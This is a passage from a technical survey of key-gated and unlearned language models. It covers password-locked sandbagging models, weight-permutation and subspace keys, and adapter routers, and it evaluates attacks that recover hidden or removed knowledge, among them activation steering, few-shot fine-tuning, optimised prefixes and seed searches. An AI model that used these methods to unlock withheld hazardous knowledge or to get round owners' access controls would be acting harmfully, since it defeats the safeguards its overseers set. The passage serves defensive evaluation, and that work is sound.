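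Other recent attacks change the model's activations directly. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) describes a direction in the activations along which the locked and unlocked states are at two distinct points. Moving the activations from the locked point to the unlocked one recovered 90 to 101 per cent of the hidden ability on new questions, while a random change recovered none. The method matched fine-tuning on eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, so the weakness isn't limited to the 7-billion-parameter models of 2024. It worked almost as well on two Mistral models that Hofstätter and colleagues had released, but recovered only 44 per cent in a Gemma model.

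*A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) reports that reusing internal states the model had computed from a password-like string fully restored abilities hidden by two kinds of lock in three models. A wrong password worked as well as the right one, and part of the password restored part of the ability. An attacker who can manipulate activations may therefore need to know only roughly what a password looks like.

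### Locket

Locket (He et al.) is built for companies that want to charge separately for features such as maths or summarising. It has no password. The service identifies the customer and attaches an adapter for each feature the customer hasn't paid for. Each adapter makes the model refuse requests for that feature.

To train an adapter, the researchers repeatedly find the small change in the model's activations most likely to make it answer, then train the adapter so that the model refuses despite that change. Attaching several adapters at once made the model refuse everything, sometimes by repeating "Sorry", so the researchers limit the combined adapter's strength.

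Locket refused all ordinary requests for a single locked feature. Adversarial prompts got past it in at most 5 per cent of attempts, even when the attacker could refine them on an exact copy of the system. The password locks in the same study did far worse on the same keyword-based score.

These tests don't cover fine-tuning. He et al. exclude it because customers can only send prompts, which is reasonable for a hosted service that doesn't let customers train the model. But the protection depends on the company's control of the server, because Locket leaves the base model unchanged and anyone who obtained the weights could run it without the adapters.

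The study also found that adding a second password lock can largely undo the first. A lock on maths cut DeepSeek-7B-Math's maths score from 40 per cent to zero. When the researchers also locked database queries, the score rose back to 35 per cent, and with circuit breaking added it reached 38. An owner who adds a new lock should retest all the earlier ones.

### Telling recovery from teaching

Fine-tuning on enough good demonstrations can teach a model a skill it never had, so a higher score afterward does not prove that the fine-tuning recovered gated knowledge.

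Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a way to measure how much a model learns from its training data that also helps on new examples. They add up how badly the model predicts each training answer just before training on it, then subtract what the finished model would score on the same number of new examples:

EDL = Σᵢ ℓᵢ − n · L

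Here ℓᵢ = −log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ) is the number of bits needed to encode the i-th answer, using a model trained on all the earlier ones. L is the finished model's average number of bits per answer on new examples, and n is the number of training examples. If the training answers are random, the excess description length (EDL) is about zero, because nothing the model learns from them helps it predict new answers.

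One of their toy models helps explain why a single demonstration can unlock a model. If a model could apply any of m rules to a task, and an example fits only one of them, that example is enough to identify the rule. A password-locked model has learned two ways to answer, so choosing between them takes only one bit of information. A worked solution provides that bit if the weak model would almost never write it. Teaching a task with many separate parts takes longer, because the examples have to cover all the parts.

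Experiments also support this. *Bits That Count* reports that when a model already has an ability, a few bits in a single example can often unlock a large share of its best performance. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can close up to half of a performance gap. Such a small number of parameters has little room to store a new skill.

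A model also learns a fact faster if the fact is latent, meaning the model has already partly encoded it. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) reports this for fine-tuning on pairs of medical terms and their identifiers. A term could be latent in one model and unknown in another, so a comparison between models is fair only if both start from the same base.

### A fine-tuning test with a control

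The tester first measures the locked model with and without the key. They then fine-tune it and a clean control on the same demonstrations, with the same settings, and test both on problems that neither has seen. If A(n) is the accuracy after n demonstrations and A(key) is the accuracy with the key, the share of the hidden ability that has returned is

R(n) = [A(n) − A(0)] / [A(key) − A(0)]

The control is hard to obtain for an ordinary skill, because the base model learned it during pretraining. Greenblatt and colleagues had only a rough substitute, Pythia-1B, which was still weak after they trained it on strong answers to a tenth of the problems (about 380 for code). This suggests that one demonstration did not teach the locked model to code, but Pythia-1B is much smaller than the locked model. An owner can get a proper control by gating an invented skill, which no model has learned elsewhere.

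Suppose an owner gates a model's ability to translate into an invented language behind a key, and the control model had the same training without that language. With the key, the locked model translates 88 per cent of 500 new sentences correctly. These numbers are illustrative.

| Demonstrations | Locked model, no key | Control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 74% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 86% | 81% |

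After 10 demonstrations, the locked model has regained 84 per cent of the hidden ability [(74 − 2) / (88 − 2)], while the control has barely improved. Ten demonstrations can't teach the language, so the locked model must have recovered knowledge it already had.

After 1,000 demonstrations, the locked model has regained 98 per cent, but the control has nearly caught up, and the five-point gap is only about twice its standard error. Most of the locked model's score could have come from what the demonstrations taught it, rather than from recovered knowledge. An attacker with 1,000 good demonstrations could have trained almost any similar model and had little need for the gated one. The small budget is therefore the more informative test of the gate. A tester who ran only the large one could easily misread the result in either direction.

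The tester should try several numbers of demonstrations, such as 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, and repeat each test with different random seeds. The tester should also vary where the demonstrations come from. Answers from the keyed model give the attacker's best case. Answers from another strong model, from a weak model and on a neighbouring subject show how much the attack depends on the quality and subject of the demonstrations. The tester should choose training settings using a separate set of problems, not the final test.

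A control can also fail early on because it hasn't learned the expected answer format. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the part that contains the answer, so that this failure isn't mistaken for a missing skill.

Fine-tuning sometimes does worse than prompting, so the tester should also put the same demonstrations in the prompt. If a program can check the answers, the tester should also try reinforcement learning.

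### Skills and separate facts

Training on a few examples of a skill can restore it because the examples all depend on the same underlying ability, but facts about different people aren't connected in this way. If an attacker trains the model on Bob's salary, that example contains no information about Alice's. It can help the attacker recover her salary only by changing the gate so that the model starts to reveal what it already stores.

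This makes invented facts a cleaner test than skills. The control can't infer a held-out salary from other biographies, however many it is trained on, so teaching can't be mistaken for recovery. Reinforcement learning is also a poor way to recover Alice's salary. The attacker would need to know the right answer to reward it, and 32,000 blind guesses, the number made in expert iteration, would have only an 8 per cent chance of including it.

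Training on some gated facts can probably help recover others only with certain kinds of gate. In the 2024 experiments, training on MMLU answers in one group of subjects helped restore performance in others, and many of those questions test factual knowledge. That lock made the model answer badly in general, so training could undo it for many facts at once. MMLU questions also list the right answer among the options, so answering them is easier than recalling a salary.

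El Feghali and colleagues fine-tuned their weight-keyed model on half of the invented biographies and recovered none of the held-out ones. They contrast this with how easily password locks can be opened. But the password locks protected skills and multiple-choice knowledge, so part of the difference may come from what the gates protected rather than where the key acts. A fair comparison would put the same biographies behind both kinds of gate.

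An attacker may not need any outside facts. *Sleeping Secrets* (2026), a privacy study, reports that fine-tuning six models on model-generated text raised the recovery of private data in every model and with every random seed. The study doesn't test a keyed gate, but its result is a reason to add a run in which the attacker trains only on the gated model's own outputs.

As in the test with partly correct keys, the tester should also record the probability the model gives to each right answer. With 400,000 equally likely salaries, a model with no information about them needs log₂ 400,000 = 18.6 bits to encode one. If the control stays near 18.6 bits after training and the locked model falls to 12, the locked model gives the right salary about 100 times the probability that the control does, even though it may never print it.

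Liu and colleagues reported no fine-tuning test of SudoLM. El Feghali and colleagues argue that it shares the weakness of other prompt-keyed gates. This seems likely, because SudoLM is trained to refuse when the key is absent. An owner could check by training the gated model to answer questions about 10 of the 20 protected authors without the key, then asking it about the other 10.

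## Keys that change the weights or activations instead of the prompt

A little training on good answers can open a gate whose key is in the prompt, so some developers have made the key part of the model's computation instead. The key may rearrange the weights, change the activations, or select which extra weights the model uses. Nobody can enter such a key by chance through a prompt, but an attacker who has the model's files can still search for it or bypass it.

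### Two arrangements of the same weights

El Feghali and colleagues' Tiered Language Models, published in June 2026, are designed to let an owner release a model's weights to everyone while reserving some of its abilities for people with a key. The key is a list of swaps, each of which exchanges an attention head or a neuron in one layer with one in another layer. Applying the swaps changes the model from its public arrangement to the keyed one without changing the values of the weights.

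An owner can't add this kind of key to a finished model. Randomly swapping 5 per cent of the weights in Qwen-3-8B cut its MMLU accuracy from 74.7 to 50.8 per cent. A tiered model has to learn both arrangements of its weights from the start, in two stages.

In the first stage, both arrangements learn from ordinary public text. Call the weights that the key moves S (about 5 per cent of the total) and the rest R. If L_pub and L_key are the losses of the two arrangements, the training updates follow

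gradient for S = ∇L_key

gradient for R = ½ ∇L_pub + ½ ∇L_key

The public arrangement has no influence on S, so it can reduce its loss only through R. As a result, it comes to depend less on S, and later changes to S harm it less.

In the second stage, the researchers freeze R and train only S on the private data, in the keyed arrangement. They minimise

L = L_priv + β · KL(public model before ‖ public model now), with β = 0.1

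The KL term measures how much the public arrangement's predictions on ordinary text have changed since the first stage. After this training, anyone who downloads the model has the weights that encode Alice's salary, but some of them are in the wrong layers in the public arrangement.

The researchers trained a model with 180 million parameters on 18 billion tokens of English and one with 650 million parameters on 65 billion tokens. Running the keyed arrangement on only every twentieth training step added about 5 per cent to the computation and worked almost as well as running it on every step. The smaller model needed about 6 per cent more steps than an ordinary model to reach the same public loss.

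The gate worked well on three kinds of private material when nobody was attacking it. When the larger model learned Spanish in the keyed arrangement, the public arrangement's loss on Spanish did not improve. After training on instructions, the keyed arrangement won more than 85 per cent of comparisons on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction-following, while the public one won about 15 per cent. The smaller model memorised all 400 invented biographies but recalled none of them in the public arrangement.

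### Three attacks on the permutation

In the fine-tuning attack, the attacker knows 200 of the biographies and trains all the weights of the public arrangement on them. The model learned these 200 within a few passes through the data. Even after 100 passes, it answered no questions about the other 200, and neither did the two comparison models that had never seen them.

This is good evidence of resistance to the attack that unlocked password-locked models, but the score is too coarse to show a small leak. Guessing alone should get about three of the 200 held-out ages right, which is 0.4 per cent of the 800 held-out facts. The published curves are at zero for all three models, so they don't show these correct guesses and would not show a leak of the same size.

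Exact-match scores can also miss a partial leak. If fine-tuning reduced the number of bits needed to encode Alice's salary from 18.6 to 10, the attacker would have narrowed 400,000 possible salaries to the equivalent of about 1,000, but the model would still almost never print the right one. Comparing the probabilities that the three models assign to the held-out facts would have detected this.

In the second attack, part of the key has leaked. The researchers applied random portions of the correct swaps, from 5 to 100 per cent in steps of five, and averaged 100 draws for each. Accuracy stayed near zero until about 90 per cent of the key was applied, then rose steeply. Counting individual correct tokens instead of whole answers gave the same result. This key is much stricter than the prompt triggers that fired on a single token. El Feghali and colleagues write that it behaves "more like a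 cryptographic secret than a soft access control", but add that the curve is not a formal guarantee.

The curve covers only an attacker who applies the leaked swaps and does nothing else. Someone with 80 per cent of the key could apply it and then fine-tune the model on the 200 known biographies, which might repair the damage from the missing swaps. Nobody has tested this. A real leak might also consist of all the swaps for a few layers rather than a random sample.

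The third attack searches the weights for the keyed units (the heads and neurons that the key moves). After private training, keyed neurons tend to have smaller weights than others in the same layer. The researchers ranked the units by weight size and picked the smallest, giving the attacker the correct number to pick. At best, about 54 per cent of the picks were keyed units, far more than chance would give. Because the number of picks equals the number of keyed units, this is also the share of keyed units found and the F1 score.

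The signal was weaker in a model with three keys, where the best combined attack scored 41 per cent. The researchers attribute this to training several tiers, but a difference in the training settings may also explain it. The two-tier runs included a small penalty on the size of the keyed weights, which could shrink them, and the three-tier run did not. An owner could test this explanation by repeating the two-tier training without the penalty.

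### What a better search could use

El Feghali and colleagues acknowledge that they have no proof of security and did not test structured searches for the permutation, analysis of the activations, or attacks that combine weight statistics with knowledge of the task. The design is more exposed to such attacks than one would expect from the size of the key.

An attacker can recognise the right arrangement without knowing any private facts, because the first training stage makes the keyed arrangement good at ordinary English, whereas most permutations damage a model. An attacker with 200 biographies can also score a candidate arrangement by the probability it gives to the facts they already know. The fine-tuning test gave the attacker these biographies but no search over arrangements, while the partial-key test allowed a search but provided no biographies.

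The number of possible keys is enormous. If N units can move and the key contains k swaps, the number of keys is

M = N! / [(N − 2k)! · 2ᵏ · k!]

Calculating separately for heads and neurons, the researchers estimate that the smaller model's key takes at least 5.85 kibibytes, or about 47,900 bits, to encode. But their timing test lists only 2 head swaps and 878 neuron swaps for a model of this size. In a model with 180 million parameters, that few swaps would take fewer than 47,900 bits to encode, so the two figures probably describe keys of different sizes.

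If an attacker somehow identified the smaller key's 1,756 neurons, there would be about 2⁸²⁰⁰ ways to pair them up. Many of these pairings produce the same model, because a layer adds up the contributions of its neurons in any order. For example, if neurons a and c are in layer 3 and neurons b and d are in layer 9, swapping a with b and c with d gives the same function as swapping a with d and c with b. The same is true of attention heads.

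The attacker therefore doesn't need to find each neuron's partner, only the layer it should move to. In a model with 12 layers, each neuron has 11 possible destinations, so there are at most 11¹⁷⁵⁶, or about 2⁶¹⁰⁰, different arrangements to consider. Blind search is still hopeless. But if some score could show whether a single neuron fits better in another layer, the attacker would need only

1,756 × 11 = 19,316 tests

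The main open question about this gate is whether such a score exists. Accuracy on the biographies doesn't help, because it stays near zero until almost the whole key is in place. Loss on ordinary text might work better, because each keyed neuron was trained to work in its destination layer. It might also fail, because the public arrangement already handles English well. A single correct move could therefore raise the loss, in which case the loss would have to rise for a long time before it fell.

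An owner can test this with little effort because they know the key. They can take a sample of keyed neurons, copy each one into its correct layer and into several wrong ones, and record the change in loss for each copy. If the changes in loss are no different for correct and wrong layers, the gate has passed a test of its most plausible weakness. The owner should repeat the measurement with 25, 50 and 75 per cent of the key already applied, and with the probability of known private facts as the score.

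The owner also has to be careful about publishing more than one version of the weights. The second training stage changes only S, so anyone who can compare the weights from before and after private training can identify the keyed units exactly, without relying on their size. Publishing an update with new private facts under the same key would have the same effect. The comparison doesn't reveal where the units belong, but it gives the attacker the starting point assumed in the calculation above.

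In the version with several tiers, each key acts on its own set of weights, and a higher tier also applies all the lower keys. The researchers trained three tiers on German, Turkish and Spanish, and the public loss varied by less than 0.005 nats, the natural-logarithm unit of loss. They did not test whether someone with the German key can work out the Turkish one. That person knows which units the German key moves and could use them as labelled examples to find the units that other keys move.

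All three attacks used the 180-million-parameter model. The largest tiered model so far has 650 million parameters, and larger ones may store private knowledge differently or leak it in new ways. Testing this would require training a larger model from scratch.

### A secret subspace

*SpanKey* leaves the weights where they are and changes the activations. The owner chooses m secret directions in the much larger space of activations at some layer and stores them as the rows of a matrix B. For each authorised request, the software draws m random numbers α and combines the directions into a key vector:

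k = αᵀB

It then replaces the activations h with h + γk or with h ⊙ (1 + γ tanh k), where γ controls the strength and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. Any combination of the secret directions is a valid key, so the valid keys form a lower-dimensional subspace of a space with thousands of dimensions.

A network trained only with valid keys may learn to ignore them. An image classifier trained this way, using the multiplying version, scored 90.4 per cent with a valid key and 90.1 per cent with a random wrong one. Adding a "reject" output and training the network to choose it when the key is wrong solved this. Accuracy was then 90.3 per cent with a valid key and zero with a wrong one. The same method worked on a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, that classified film reviews as positive or negative. The model was right 94.5 per cent of the time with a valid key and rejected every input with a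 wrong one.

The wrong keys were random vectors, so this test is similar to SudoLM's test with thirty random strings. A random vector in 3,136 dimensions has on average only 0.26 per cent of its squared length inside an eight-dimensional subspace, so random trials almost never come close to a valid key. A near-miss test could mix a valid vector with a random one in different proportions to find the proportion at which the gate opens. Another could give the attacker seven of the eight directions.

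An attacker who knows the subspace can open the gate without searching for a particular key. On a model that recognises handwritten digits, one random key from the subspace gave 99.2 per cent accuracy. Trying 300 keys, or optimising one over 300 gradient steps, gave at most 99.3 per cent.

An attacker may be able to learn the subspace without stealing B. Eight linearly independent valid keys for a layer determine its eight-dimensional subspace, so anyone who collects them can compute the subspace and make new keys. Cancelling the stolen keys would not help, because the model accepts keys from the whole subspace. The owner would have to choose a new subspace and retrain the model. *SpanKey* does not test this kind of leak.

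The paper also tests an attacker who has the weights but not B. Without any key, the digit model rejected its input 99.2 per cent of the time, though in another test of the same set-up it still classified 18.3 per cent of the digits correctly. The attacker did far better by removing the reject output and fine-tuning. With 50 labelled digits, accuracy returned to 97.9 per cent, compared with 64.8 per cent for a new model trained on the same 50, so most of the performance came from recovering what the locked model had already learned rather than from teaching it again. With 5,000 digits the new model reached 96.9 per cent, so starting from the locked model gave little advantage.

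An attacker may not even need those 50 examples. *SpanKey* explains that the network can reject an input by raising only the reject output, which leaves the order of the other outputs unchanged. An attacker could ignore that output and take the highest of the rest. *SpanKey* reports no such test on the standard design, but in a variant that put the rejection signal on a separate output, the main classifier still gave the right answer 86.2 per cent of the time with a wrong key, compared with 88.2 per cent with a valid one.

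The paper makes no cryptographic claims and states that the gate fails if the weights leak together with a little labelled data. Most of its evidence comes from classifiers, which choose among a few labels. In its one test of text generation, a small GPT-2 model predicted text well with a valid key and very poorly without one, but the test did not put specific facts behind the key.

### Scrambled hidden states

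*Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)*, from December 2025, scrambles the activations just before the output layer, which turns them into words. The scrambling is a matrix

T = P · S · H₁ · H₂ · H₃

where P shuffles the entries, S flips some of their signs, and each H is a reflection. The matrix is easy to reverse for anyone who knows how the server made it. The server derives a new one for each request from its own secret, the user's role and a random number. Authorised users should get activations in their normal form, while everyone else gets a one-line block message.

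The model also learns to respond to a key in the prompt. There are three roles, for general questions, code and maths, each with its own key. Half of the training examples start with a role's key and have a normal answer, while the other half lack the key and have the block message as the answer.

The perplexity of Llama 3.2 3B, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 31 with the key to 1.25 million without it. In service, though, the software answers an unauthorised request with the block message and doesn't run the model, so an attacker who can only send prompts never sees this degraded output.

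An attacker who has the model's files can see the activations before they are scrambled and can remove the scrambling code. The paper assumes that nobody can do this, but its results suggest that removal would be easy. Five different scramblings produced identical answers to all six test prompts when the key was present, as would happen if the scrambling and its inverse cancelled out. In that case, an authorised user gets the ordinary activations, and so would someone who had deleted the scrambling code. The remaining obstacle would be the model's training to print the block message, which is a prompt-keyed lock of the kind that fine-tuning has opened in other models.

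The gate's resistance to outsiders' guesses depends on ordinary software, which checks for the key's exact sequence of tokens when the user types it. A nearly correct key shouldn't pass that check, but the paper doesn't give the length of the keys or report any test with random or nearly correct strings. Its only wrong-key test uses each role's valid key on the other roles' questions. Keys unlocked their own role's answers at least 91 per cent of the time and another role's up to 10 per cent of the time. This leakage would matter to an owner who sold access to the roles separately.

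The samples are also small, with about 20 items for each main task. Even if all 20 requests without a key fail, the true success rate could be as high as 14 per cent, by the same calculation as for SudoLM's wrong keys.

### A key that selects an adapter

The router in *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (latest version October 2026) selects between an adapter trained on the private data and one trained on a version of that data with the personal details removed. The router receives the typed key as a single special token with its own vector, or embedding.

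The router reads only the first token. The researchers tried all 128,259 tokens in Llama-3.2-1B's vocabulary in that position, and only the key selected the revealing adapter. For every other token, the router gave the safe adapter a probability of at least 0.993. This is the most complete guessing test of any gate discussed here, though it covers only one key and one trained router.

They also sent 3,922 prompts with correct, altered, misplaced or missing keys, and the router handled all of them as intended. Most of these prompts combine a few versions of the key with 253 different texts that the router never reads, which is close to running each test 253 times. The result is therefore weaker evidence than 3,922 distinct tests would be.

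Private data can leak even when the correct adapter is chosen. In 15,000 generated samples, the model revealed 46 private strings with the right key and 3 with a wrong one. Given 50 candidate names for a blank in a legal document, the attacker picked the right one 29.4 per cent of the time with the key and 11.8 per cent without it, compared with 2 per cent for random guessing. Some of the difference between 11.8 and 2 may come from clues in the document rather than from private training. Testing a model that was never trained on the private data would show how much, but the paper doesn't include this control.

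### A 119-bit key and a shorter seed

The keys in this system have 20 characters, each an upper-case letter, a lower-case letter or a digit. That gives

62²⁰ ≈ 7 × 10³⁵ ≈ 2¹¹⁹

possible keys. The chance that a billion random guesses include the right one is about 2⁻⁸⁹, as the paper says. This is the nominal key space, and it is the right figure for someone who has to send guesses to the service as text.

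The router's input is an embedding made from the key, not the 20 characters themselves. To make it, the software runs the key through MD5, a function that turns any text into 32 hexadecimal digits, and keeps a fixed-length part of the result as a number. It then adds the average of the corresponding numbers for all the keys in the system. The sum is the seed for a random-number generator, which always produces the same embedding from the same seed.

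There can't be more embeddings than seeds, so someone who has the base model and the router can ignore the text, generate the embedding for each seed, and check which adapter the router selects. The time this takes depends on how many hexadecimal digits the software keeps. The paper does not state that number, but each digit carries four bits. The table assumes a single key and 10,000 tests per second, a plausible rate because each test runs the model on only two tokens.

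| Digits kept | Embeddings to search | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2³² ≈ 4.3 × 10⁹ | 5 days |
| 12 | 2⁴⁸ ≈ 2.8 × 10¹⁴ | 890 years |
| 16 | 2⁶⁴ ≈ 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 58 million years |
| All 32 | About 2¹¹⁹, limited by the number of keys | 2 × 10²⁴ years |

If the software keeps only eight hexadecimal digits, the attacker has to search 32 bits instead of the key's nominal 119, so a billion tries have a 23 per cent chance of success rather than 2⁻⁸⁹. Making the key 40 characters long would not change that. With several keys in the system, adding the average could at most double the number of seeds. The random-number generator could reduce that number, since some generators use only 32 bits of the seed they receive.

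*Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* correctly argues that the shortened hash makes it impractical to reconstruct the key from its embedding. A shorter seed makes reconstruction even harder, but it also makes the embedding easier to find. With a 32-bit seed, about 2⁸⁷ different keys share each embedding, so an attacker who finds the seed can't tell which of them the owner issued. Typing one of the others into the service wouldn't work either, because the private tokenizer recognises only the real key.

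Whether the seed search helps an attacker depends on which files have leaked. An attacker who has the key's embedding can use it directly, and one who has the revealing adapter can attach it to the base model and ignore the router. The seed search helps only someone who has the router and can feed it vectors, but has neither the embedding nor free use of the adapter. Even then, using gradients might be a faster way to find a vector that opens the gate. The vocabulary sweep tested ordinary tokens, not arbitrary vectors, and the paper lists adaptive search of the router's inputs as future work.

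An owner can remove the seed problem by drawing the embedding from a full-strength source of random numbers and storing it, without using a hash. To judge any other gate, a tester should follow the key through each step of the software and count the different values each step can produce. The step with the fewest possible values limits the effective key space for an attacker who can insert values at that point.

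| Design | Tests run | Tests missing |
|---|---|---|
| Tiered Language Model (rearranged weights) | Fine-tuning on half of the biographies; random parts of the key; picking out keyed units by size | Search guided by loss or known facts; fine-tuning with part of the key applied; comparison of two releases; use of one tier's key to find another's; attacks on models above 180 million parameters |
| SpanKey (secret subspace) | Random wrong vectors; random valid vectors; no key; fine-tuning on 50 to 5,000 labelled examples; a new classifier built on early activations | Vectors partly inside the subspace; reconstruction from leaked keys; ignoring the reject output in the standard design; recall of gated facts |
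| K-OTG (scrambled activations) | No key; valid keys on other roles' questions; five scramblings of each prompt | Random and near-miss strings; removal of the scrambling code; fine-tuning; larger samples |
| Key-gated adapter routing | Every token in the vocabulary; altered and misplaced keys; extraction of private data without the key | Search over seeds or arbitrary vectors; the full sweep on other keys and models; a control without private training in the candidate-name test |

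## Testing whether removed knowledge is gone

An owner who wants nobody to have certain knowledge, even with a key, can use unlearning instead of a gate. In most published tests, unlearning mainly trains a model to stop giving the answers, and a short attack can bring most of them back. Owners may claim that unlearning leaves nothing to unlock, but these results contradict that.

### Two ways to unlearn

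Unlearning needs a forget set, which contains the knowledge to remove, and a retain set, which contains material the model should keep. Training minimises

L = L_forget + γ · L_retain

where γ controls how strongly the model has to preserve everything else. Methods differ mainly in the first term.

The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training and raises the model's loss on the forget set. That loss has no upper limit, so long training ruins the model. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) introduced NPO to fix this. It adapts DPO, the method that trains SudoLM's gate, but drops the preferred answer and keeps only the rejected one, which here is the old answer y to the prompt x. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) gives the loss, averaged over the forget set, as

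L_NPO = (2/β) · log(1 + r^β), with r = f(y | x) / f₀(y | x)

As in DPO, f is the probability under the model in training and f₀ the probability under a frozen copy. Differentiating with respect to log f shows how hard the training pushes the old answer down:

w = 2r^β / (1 + r^β)

At the start r is 1, so w is 1 and NPO acts like gradient ascent. If β is 0.1 and the answer has become 10²⁰ times less likely, w is only 0.02. Training has almost stopped by then because the old answer is improbable, but the loss doesn't measure whether the weights still contain that answer.

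Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) disturbs the model's activations instead. Li, Pan and colleagues introduced it in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), together with a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology and cybersecurity. As *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) explains, RMU pushes the activations for forget-set text towards a fixed random vector and holds those for retain-set text in place. With squared distances, the loss is

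L_RMU = ‖h(x_forget) − c·u‖² + α · ‖h(x_retain) − h₀(x_retain)‖²

Here h is the activation at a chosen layer, h₀ is the same activation in the original model, u is a random direction and c sets the length of u. When a question is about dangerous viruses, the model's later layers receive something close to noise, and the model often produces gibberish.

### A gate without an issued key

RMU trains a model to treat virology differently from other subjects, so the model has to recognise virology. It therefore learns a gate, a condition that determines whether the knowledge appears. Although nobody designed a trigger for this gate, any input that stops the model from recognising the subject may open it.

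NPO's condition is less explicit. It lowers the probability of certain answers to certain prompts, but a different prompt may still lead to the fact. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) reports that a model can often reconstruct an unlearned fact by reasoning over related knowledge that the training did not target. For example, a model that no longer outputs Alice's salary might still output Bob's salary and the fact that Alice earns twice as much.

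*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) provides some evidence that the facts survive. The researchers used data about authors other than the ones the model had unlearned to build a steering vector, a direction added to the model's activations. Adding it recovered some of the forgotten answers, while a random vector recovered far fewer. The vector was built to exclude the forgotten facts, so the answers must have come mostly from the model's weights.

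### Unlearning compared with refusal training

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, asked whether unlearning protects knowledge any better than training a model to refuse. They compared three versions of Zephyr-7B: the published RMU model, one they trained with NPO, and one they trained with DPO to refuse hazardous questions. They tested each version on WMDP-Bio, the 1,273 biology questions in the WMDP benchmark. Each question has four options, and they counted the one the model gave the highest probability as its answer, so a refusal couldn't hide what the model knew.

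| Attack | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Reading the answer from a middle layer | 31.8% | 38.6% | 48.2% |
| Fine-tuning on 5 forget-set examples | 62.4% | 47.4% | 57.3% |
| Fine-tuning on 10 retain-set examples | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |
| Removing directions from the activations | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| Optimised prefix | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |
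| Removing critical neurons | 54.0% | 40.4% | 50.4% |

The original model scored 64.4 per cent. The RMU model returned to that level when the researchers removed one direction at each layer, found by comparing its activations with the original model's. They didn't change any weights, so the knowledge was still in them. Using ten examples from the retain set, which is by definition separate from the forget set, restored the score almost as well.

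In earlier tests, GCG, the standard gradient-guided search, had reportedly failed against RMU. Łucki and colleagues changed the search to look for a prefix that would stop the model from recognising a question's hazardous subject. The optimised prefix needed only six questions from the benchmark and worked across all of it. With such a prefix the model could also hold a conversation again, but its written answers were often wrong and overconfident, so the multiple-choice score overstates how useful the recovered model would be.

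The results also show how a probe can mislead. The researchers used Logit Lens, which converts the activations at each layer directly into words. They found almost nothing with it in the RMU model, even though that model still had all its knowledge, because RMU scrambles the activations that the probe uses.

NPO looks more thorough than RMU, but some of its resistance may be general damage, since the NPO model's MMLU score fell from 58.1 to 52.1 per cent. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues also found in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) that always choosing the longest option on WMDP-Bio scores 46 per cent, much higher than the 25 per cent expected from random guessing among four options. Several of the attacks on NPO ended near 46 per cent, so they may have restored a test-taking habit and little knowledge of biology. RMU's scores above 60 per cent are much harder to explain this way.

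### Retraining on some facts and testing others

Fine-tuning on forget-set examples leaves a doubt about whether the attack recovered the knowledge or taught it again. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test to separate the two. They start from a strict definition. Take a question whose answer Y nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If θ is the trained model's weights and U is the unlearning process, the process has removed the answer only if

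I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. In other words, the unlearned weights would look no different if history had gone the other way.

Nobody can compute how much removed knowledge remains in a large model's weights, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an attack. They make the model unlearn a set of independent facts, split the facts at random into two parts, retrain the model on one part (T) and test it on the other (V). The facts in T don't reveal those in V, so any facts in V that the model recovers must still have been in its weights.

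They used Llama 3 8B and several sets of facts, including the years of 20th-century events and a version of WMDP with overlapping questions removed. T had 628 questions and V had 157. The unlearning used plain text and the later steps used multiple-choice questions, which prevented a model from passing by forgetting only one format. The methods were RMU, gradient ascent combined with a retain loss, and training on wrong answers. The score was

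Recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model / accuracy on V of the original model

with both models retrained on T. For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88 per cent for every method, provided the unlearning hadn't cost the model more than 5 per cent of its accuracy on the retain set. Stronger unlearning didn't help much. When the researchers increased RMU's strength until accuracy on the retain set fell to 25 per cent, retraining still restored most of the forgotten years.

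Training the model to hide particular facts made little difference either. The researchers taught a model random birthdays, then trained it to forget some and keep others. This second step changed only layers that had played no part in learning the birthdays, so the information must still have been there. Accuracy on the forgotten birthdays fell to 35 per cent, but retraining on some of them raised accuracy on the rest to 83 per cent.

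In one experiment, the retraining attack mostly failed. The researchers fine-tuned a model on random birthdays, then applied each unlearning method in the ordinary way. Retraining still recovered a large share of the birthdays after RMU, but the recovery rate for the other two methods was below 35 per cent, about what a model with no knowledge of the birthdays would score. A model that had never seen them reached 31.2 per cent accuracy after the same retraining, which would be a recovery rate of about 31 per cent if the original model was close to perfect.

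Invented facts, such as the salary of a made-up person called Alice, give a clean control for testing unlearning. But they are usually added by fine-tuning, and fine-tuned facts seem easier to remove than pretrained ones. A method that removes Alice's salary may therefore fail to remove real knowledge of virology. Deeb and Roger tested only one set of fine-tuned facts, so it is unclear how general the difference is.

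### Estimating what prompts could do

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) argue that attacks on weights and activations are informative even for a model offered only through an API, where retraining may not seem like a threat. Testers can't conclude from failed prompts that no prompt works, but a stronger kind of attack may give them a safer estimate of what an undiscovered prompt could do.

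One study tested whether removed knowledge was gone from 65 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Sixty-four were saved during training with eight unlearning methods, eight per method, and the other was a published model. The study used five attacks that search for prompts and six that change weights or activations. For each method, the table shows the version with the best balance between forgetting and general ability.

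| Model | WMDP-Bio, no attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Long-answer quality (0–1) |
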